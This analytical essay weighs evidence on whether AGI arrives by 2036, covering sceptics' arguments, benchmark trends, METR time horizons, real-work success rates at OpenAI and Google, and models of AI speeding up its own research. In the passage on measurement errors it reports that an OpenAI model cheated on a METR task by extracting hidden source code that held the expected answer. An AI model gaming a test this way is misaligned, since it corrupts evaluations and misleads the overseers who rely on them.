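The survey is weaker evidence than the 76% figure suggests. Respondents chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 170 people who had chosen the topic. Two-thirds of all respondents worked in universities, which mostly can't afford to train the largest models. The respondents also answered by early 2025, before most of the progress described below.

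The question asked only whether scaling current approaches would succeed. A researcher who expected one new idea in 2029 and AGI in 2032 could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". The result is good evidence that many academics expected present methods to need advances beyond scale, but poor evidence about how long those further advances will take.

### A proof that learning cannot work

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further and claim a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer with ideal data, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour that a person might show in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, such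 that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

*B*ₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, so the fraction is the chance that a random guess is human-like. The last term, ε(*n*), is a margin that may shrink as the length *n* of the situation's description grows, but not too quickly. The conclusion is more striking because the program only has to beat random guessing by a little.

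The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the engineer had an efficient method that always found such a program when one existed. She could then look at examples from a distribution and decide whether some short program fits them perfectly or no short program beats chance. She would run her method and try the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. But this task is known to be at least as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP, which almost all computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. If they are right, her method can't exist. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that the AI systems of the near future will be at best "decoys" of human intelligence.

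The weak point is that the second problem is hard because *D* could be any distribution, including one designed to hide its pattern, as encryption does. An engineer who wants to imitate people needs a method that works on human behaviour, not on every possible distribution. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many towns is hard in the worst case, yet delivery companies find good routes on real maps every day.

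Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He argued that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution. In his view, anyone repairing it would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, which can make a hard problem easy when those patterns fit the data.

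Guerzhoy's reply succeeds. Existing language models give sensible answers to ordinary questions far more often than random guessing would. This suggests that human language is not one of the hard cases, although it doesn't contradict a theorem about how difficulty grows with problem size. The proof gives no reason to lower the probability of AGI by 2036.

### How the sceptics' tests turned out

Benchmarks that researchers published as hard for AI give a more direct check, because the early scores have dates.

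| Test | Early best score | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 3% (May 2025) | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |

All three September scores are from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The ARC-AGI-2 score comes from OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so it is somewhat less reliable than an independent result.

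ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on Chollet's doubt. It puts the player in a game without instructions, and the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The best AI systems could do almost nothing when the test came out, but less than six months later the best score was 62.7%. The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, went unbeaten for about five years.

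Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports using both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models. The other uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Voss suggests that the gap casts doubt on what the test measures. The gap could also mean that much of Astra's remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of what it had already seen, and that software outside the network could largely fix this.

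The FrontierMath Tier 4 scores of 5% and almost 98% come from different sets of problems. The original tier had 50 problems, and Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 after finding errors throughout the benchmark. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but hardly enough to account for a rise of that size.

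These results seriously weaken the claim that present systems can only repeat what they have seen. They weaken Chollet's version most, although companies know what kinds of puzzle ARC-AGI contains and may train on similar ones. They weaken Marcus's doubt less, because a high average score can hide occasional absurd mistakes, and 62.7% on games that people always solve is not reliable performance. FrontierMath consists of problems whose answers a program can check, so results on it provide little evidence of how well systems handle tasks such as judging a legal strategy or editing a novel.

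ARC-AGI-3 hardly addresses Karpathy's doubt. Its games are short, and the model can keep its discoveries in its context. Learning a job takes months, and no benchmark for that is as well established. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test physical work either. To test more broadly whether scaling is enough, Sarma and colleagues propose checking whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more bring robust improvement on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks.

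Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. Voss reports that one generation of Nvidia chips gave three times the performance of its predecessor for 1.7 times the power, and the next gave 2.5 times the performance for another 1.7 times the power, so the gain in performance per watt fell from about 1.8-fold to 1.5-fold. September's scores show no stall so far, though better methods could have hidden a hardware slowdown for a while.

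### Doubts about capability and doubts about adoption

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a careful case for a long wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). His median estimate was about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, with a 30% chance that it takes ten years or less. He thinks no benchmark can show how close AI is to doing real jobs, so he judges progress by revenue instead.

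Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that can be done from home. Erdil scales this up to about $20 trillion for the world and treats it as the revenue the industry would have if it automated all remote work. At Nvidia's past growth rate, reaching that figure would have taken seven or eight years from when he wrote. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew at about a tenth of that pace.

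Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed yet. Erdil noted that since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year. In the year to July 2026 it rose by about $200 billion, to $385 billion, according to the quarterly figures in Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). If it kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032. If the growth rate instead fell by 30% with each doubling, as in Erdil's preferred forecast, revenue would get there in the early or mid-2040s. The assumed slowdown therefore adds more than ten years, and the evidence for it is a comparison with other industries.

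Erdil also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step research tasks. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do well. He concludes that automating all remote work will take about as much computation as the brains of all the people now doing it perform, which the world might be able to supply in 20 years.

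That conclusion is about deployment, but a single system would meet the 2036 test even if the world had too few chips to replace a tenth of office workers. Revenue also lags behind capability, because companies must first build products and sell them. Erdil gives full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years. Since that is harder than AGI, his estimate implies at least a 30% chance of AGI by then. His argument that messy work will resist automation does concern capability, and the benchmark results do not refute it.

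In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mostly on adoption. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument could hold even if a laboratory built AGI in 2030.

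Part of their case does concern capability. An exam for lawyers tests only a fraction of what lawyers do, so a model that passes it may be far from able to do the job. AI may also have to learn much of a job from real use, where mistakes have serious consequences and feedback is slow. This is the same problem as Karpathy's, and it is the strongest part of the sceptics' case.

### How long missing ideas take to find

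Even if the sceptics are right that present designs lack something, AGI could still arrive by 2036, provided researchers find the missing idea soon enough. More people now work on AI than ever before, and they have far more computing power for experiments.

The past is only a rough guide to how often major ideas appear, because the answer depends on which ideas count as major. A strict list since the 1980s might contain backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust each weight (widely known from 1986), the LSTM (1997) and the transformer (2017). That is three ideas in about 40 years, with gaps of 11 and 20 years. A more generous list would have six, adding convolutional networks for images (1989), attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input (2014), and models trained to reason at length (2024).

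If such ideas arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of finding enough of them in the ten years to the end of 2036 is as follows.

| Past rate | At least one new idea | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| Three in 40 years | 53% | 17% |
| Six in 40 years | 78% | 44% |

These figures could be too high, since the next major idea might not be the one that AGI needs. They also include no time to develop the idea. OpenAI released GPT-3 three years after the transformer appeared, and with a similar delay, the idea would have to arrive by the end of 2033. That lowers the chance of an idea arriving in time to 41% at the slower rate and 65% at the faster one. But the figures could also be too low, because the calculation leaves out growth in computing power and the number of researchers. That growth should make discoveries more frequent unless new ideas are becoming harder to find at the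 same pace.

Sarma and colleagues describe a more pessimistic possibility, that present systems lack both what AGI needs and the creativity to invent it, so people would have to make the breakthrough themselves. This would rule out an acceleration, but it would not lower the historical rates, because people made all six earlier breakthroughs.

The missing idea may also exist already. Convolutional networks were more than 20 years old in 2012, when AlexNet, trained on graphics chips with a large collection of labelled images, made them the standard method. Researchers have published many proposals for continual learning, but few people have had the means to try them in the largest models.

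## Extrapolating from what systems can already do

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models answer nearly everything correctly. On MMLU, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A long-range forecast needs a scale with no upper limit. METR's time horizon comes closest, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and there can always be a longer task.

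### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people, by paying programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt them, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The easiest tasks, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

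AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *p* is the agent's chance of success and β is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. Both horizons describe how long the task takes a person, and the agent may finish in a fraction of that time.

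The two horizons can differ widely. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The 50% horizon has grown from seconds to many hours. The figures below are from Lee, except the last, which is from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

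| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. In later measurements the doubling time is mostly near four months, or eightfold a year. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6 it doubled every 3.4 months. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

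Even people who study these trends for a living underestimated the change. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a few weeks later. With ten months of the year left, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

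### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The faster trend might come from METR's choice of tasks, so it helps to look at a broader measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 37 benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own").

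Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It scored each curve on how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

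On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines predicted progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well, so the test doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. It also has only a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

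The acceleration therefore looks real, but Epoch AI found it in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. If scaling up that training caused the faster pace, progress could slow when the training can no longer be scaled up as quickly.

### From 16 hours to a year of work

Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was 16 hours when measured in about March 2026. It would have to double 3.4 times to reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, and 7.0 times to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours. METR put the same model's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours, and starting there adds 2.4 doublings to each target.

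| Starting point | Target | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50%) | Work-month | 3.4 | 14 months (2027) | 24 months (2028) |
| 16 hours (50%) | Work-year | 7.0 | 28 months (2028) | 49 months (2030) |
| 3.1 hours (80%) | Work-month | 5.8 | 23 months (2028) | 40 months (2029) |
| 3.1 hours (80%) | Work-year | 9.3 | 37 months (2029) | 65 months (2031) |

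Every date falls well before the end of 2036. The hardest target in the table would be reached later than that only if the horizon doubled just once every 14 months on average, half the pace of 2019 to 2025.

Some people expect the doublings to get faster. The usual reason, which Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an agent able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the 80% horizon would reach a work-year in 25 months instead of 37. A reader of Todd's essay replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can build a large feature over several weeks isn't necessarily ready to plan and lead a project of a million lines of code. The reply is persuasive, because long projects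 demand different skills as well as more endurance. It also counts somewhat against assuming that the doublings will continue at the same pace.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% threshold itself, and says there is plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. Extending the logistic curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons gives about 29 minutes at 95% and four minutes at 99%. These are rough, since the curve is least trustworthy near its ends, but they do make "16 hours" sound less impressive. Growth at a constant rate would still close the gap fairly soon. It takes 12 doublings to get from 29 minutes to a work-year, or four years at the faster pace and seven at the slower one. (People don't complete 95% of year-long projects successfully either, so this may be asking too much.)

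### What can go wrong with the measurement

METR's January revision increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When an agent begins to solve the longest tasks, METR has few harder tasks left to measure the limit of its ability, so the uncertainty grows very quickly. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of about 14 hours to eight or 20.

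Adding longer tasks is expensive. One person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. Cotra says METR has estimated the human times for its long tasks more often than it has measured them.

Cheating causes an even larger error. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts, and METR considers none of these numbers reliable. The range spans 4.6 doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace.

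In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin questions whether the tasks resemble real jobs, using METR's own list of differences. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few involve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. He also criticizes METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

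That goes too far. If METR's testers take three times as long as a typical professional on every task, all the horizons are three times too long, but the doubling time doesn't change. The trend is wrong only if the error grows with task length. The error could well grow this way, since longer tasks give an outsider more unfamiliar material to learn, but nobody has shown that it grows enough to create the exponential trend.

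METR has been moving away from short, tidy tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds tasks far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

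These weaker abilities are improving too. METR rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year ago were clearly below it. But a few such ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such work will stay hard to establish.

Forecasters also don't agree on the horizon at which an AI system counts as AGI. One might choose a work-month, because people divide most long jobs into pieces of about that size, and another might require ten work-years. Even moving the target from one work-year to ten adds only 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months. The larger problem is that these horizons measure only software work, which is just part of what AGI must be able to do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes this objection to people who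 treated METR's original study as a forecast of AGI within five years.

### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

The best check on a benchmark is whether AI does equally well at jobs that people need done. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam made this comparison in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google on how often agents finish the work that employees give them. Agents succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

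Naam compares these with the horizons that METR would be expected to find for the two companies' models. METR hasn't measured all of them, so he relies on the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The expected horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam calls the graphs "badly misleading" about what AI can do now.

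Some of the 33-fold gap probably comes from the method. Todd used a similar conversion, from Anthropic's version of the index, to predict that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours. An error of the same size would halve Naam's gap. The units also differ, because METR times skilled programmers who don't know the project. Naam notes that METR thought an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so a job that takes METR's testers two and a half hours might take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes. Together, these two corrections could explain nearly all of the gap, although the second doesn't help an employer, who has to compare the AI with its own experts.

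Some gap almost certainly remains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports that agents worked without help in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but in only 35% of those to launch a run and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

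The same report gives October success rates of 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An earlier report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September an automated "research intern" that could carry out tasks taking a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because a system can do some tasks of that length without doing most of them. But a system that needs help with about two out of three half-day tasks is less reliable than a company would expect a human intern to be.

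A different test from METR gives a less discouraging result. People have spent two years competing to cut the time needed to train a small language model, and METR estimated that each 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from a record that people had already improved many times. Four made little or no useful progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The AI was better value than a person up to a budget of at most $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage. The best agents therefore matched people over many hours of work, though METR stresses how uncertain the human cost is, and the contest is only partly like ordinary research because it is scored automatically by time.

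If Naam's 33-fold gap is entirely real and stays the same, it amounts to a delay of five doublings. At the four-month pace, that is 20 months, and the 80% horizon on real work would reach a work-year in late 2030 instead of 2029. At the seven-month pace, it is 35 months, and the date would move from 2031 to 2034. This is a serious correction to a forecast of AGI in 2028, but a fairly small one for the 2036 test.

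### Is progress on real work slower?

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. If that continues, a horizon of one work-year could be decades away, so this claim matters much more than the 33-fold gap.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. From March to October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups (their middles on a logarithmic scale), and put METR's logistic curve through the two rates for each month. The horizons are then:

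| Horizon on OpenAI's real work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon has grown almost as fast as METR's. The 80% horizon has hardly grown, which agrees with Naam. At these rates, the 50% horizon would reach a work-year at the end of 2030 and the 80% horizon in 2047, so the same small set of numbers supports both "within years" and "decades".

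The two rows differ because the October curve is flatter, which puts its 80% point much further below its 50% point. The curve is flatter because success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, relative to where each started. But neither group of tasks is close to 80% success, so the second row extends the curve far beyond the data. If both months' curves had the average of their two slopes, both horizons would have doubled about every three and a half months. Naam's estimate has a better basis because it uses monthly success rates at various task lengths.

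His period is short, though. In the four months from June to October, METR's trend predicts only one doubling, which an unusual month or a new kind of assignment could hide. The 80% horizon has also appeared to stall before. When METR measured Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 27 minutes at 80% was about the same as for older models, even though its 50% horizon set a record. Within months Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours. (METR had changed its set of tasks in between, which may account for a little of the rise.)

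The choice of tasks could distort the result in either direction. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate understates progress if people hand over harder and messier jobs as models improve, but overstates it if they learn what agents are good at and assign more of that work. Suppose monitoring, with a 79% success rate, grew from a fifth of assignments to two-fifths, and the rest was serving code, with a 25% success rate. The overall rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the model. Fixing this would require giving old and new models the same sample of real jobs.

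Impossible assignments also limit an agent's success rate, however capable the agent is. If one assignment in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to score 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, but any error in it affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

So there is good evidence of a gap between benchmarks and real work, but the evidence that the gap is growing is thin so far. It deserves more attention than four months of data normally would, because Marcus's doubts would lead one to expect slow improvement at the reliable end. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. The broader indices don't show a slowdown. Fourteen ECI points a year correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon every 4.3 months, and METR's study inside Anthropic found the company's own index rising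 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, those indices consist of benchmarks, and Naam's complaint is that benchmarks and real work have diverged.

A slowdown in compute would make the pace of the next few years even more important. Starting from OpenAI's 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon must double 12.9 times to reach a work-year. If it doubles every four months until the end of 2030, it will almost reach a work-year by then, and slower growth afterwards will add little delay. If it doubles every seven months, it will have doubled only 7.1 times by then. Under the pessimistic case described earlier, in which growth falls to 31% of its former rate after 2030, the remaining doublings would take until about 2041.

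Repeating the same measurements a year from now should show which path is more likely. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work will be just over two hours in October 2027 if it doubles every four months, but about 25 minutes if it doubles every 19 months.

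## Testing whether AI already speeds up its own development

The projections so far extend trends that human researchers produced, with more and more help from AI. If AI takes over the research, the number of researchers no longer depends on how many people a company can hire, and each new model can help design the next, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. A strong effect could bring AGI sooner than even a four-month doubling time implies. If the effect is weak, progress will probably slow after 2030, because spending on chips can't keep growing at its recent rate.

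### When progress feeds on itself

The usual model has two quantities. *S* is the level of a company's software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of computation, and *R* is the amount of research it does. Software then improves according to

growth rate of *S* ∝ *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation to study compute slowdowns, but counted only experimental compute as research. As before, λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ is probably below one, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

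As long as people do the research, *R* depends on hiring and budgets. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles whenever *S* does. Putting *S* in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If β is larger, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Researchers usually quote the ratio *r* = λ/β, which has to exceed one for progress to accelerate. They call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new chips.

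The table shows how long ten doublings of *S*, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months and β were 1.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | takes 52% longer | 61 years |
| 1 | takes equally long | 5 years |
| 1.2 | takes 13% less time | 2.9 years |
| 3.6 | takes 84% less time | 7 months |

The top and bottom rows use the ends of the range for *r* that Davidson and Houlden considered plausible in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their central estimate is 1.2. With the same starting pace, the resulting times range from a few months to most of a lifetime.

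The equation can't hold forever, since with *r* above one its solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Davidson and Houlden therefore cap how efficient software can get. They also allow for diminishing returns when many AI researchers work in parallel, and for a jump in pace when AI first takes over from people. They estimate a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

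Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already argued from past data that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. The data leave considerable doubt, though. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of one, with much of the probability above it. The underlying measures of research and progress are both poor.

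Poor measurements leave a wide range of possible values for *r*. When research grows steadily, *r* is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research. Assuming research has grown fourfold a year, *r* is roughly 0.8 if efficiency improved threefold a year and 1.7 if it improved tenfold. Both rates of improvement are within the usual estimates for leading models. The fourfold figure is an assumption because nobody has a good way to combine researchers of different ability and the compute they use into a single measure. If much of the measured gain came from running the same designs at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, research contributed less to it and *r* is lower.

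### Experiments need chips

The main argument against an explosion is that AI labour can't replace computing power. A researcher with a promising idea still has to train a model to find out whether it works. Suppose that

*R* = *L*^½ × *K*^½

where *L* is labour and *K* is the compute available for experiments. If *K* stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises *R* only tenfold. Progress then accelerates only if λ/2 exceeds β, so *r* has to be above two instead of one, and Davidson and Houlden's central estimate falls well short.

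In a stricter version of the argument, faster thinking cannot substitute for experiments at all. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, researchers who think infinitely fast will only double its speed.

The usual reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. *K* then in effect doubles along with *L*, and the threshold for *r* returns to one.

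But this works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments that reach a fixed level of performance. If small tests mislead them and they have to test everything at close to the scale of the largest training runs, they will use the compute they save to run bigger experiments rather than more of them. AI researchers might also waste less compute by catching errors before a run starts and stopping hopeless runs early, but this can save no more than the compute now being wasted.

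Theory can't establish how tight the limit is, so it is more useful to check whether a company whose researchers already rely heavily on AI has sped up.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

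METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development depend on whether they include unreleased models. Three such models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5, a model it had already released, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models.

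METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it can't publish. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

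In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. This argument is reasonable against a single breakthrough but weaker against hiring and experimental compute, which can both keep growing for years. If a company makes twice the progress by paying for much more research, that doesn't show that better software speeds up the search for better software. METR saw figures for headcount and compute, so it could judge how much they mattered, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

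They can't repeat most of the others either. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public version leaves out estimates of algorithmic progress and most of the details about bottlenecks. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

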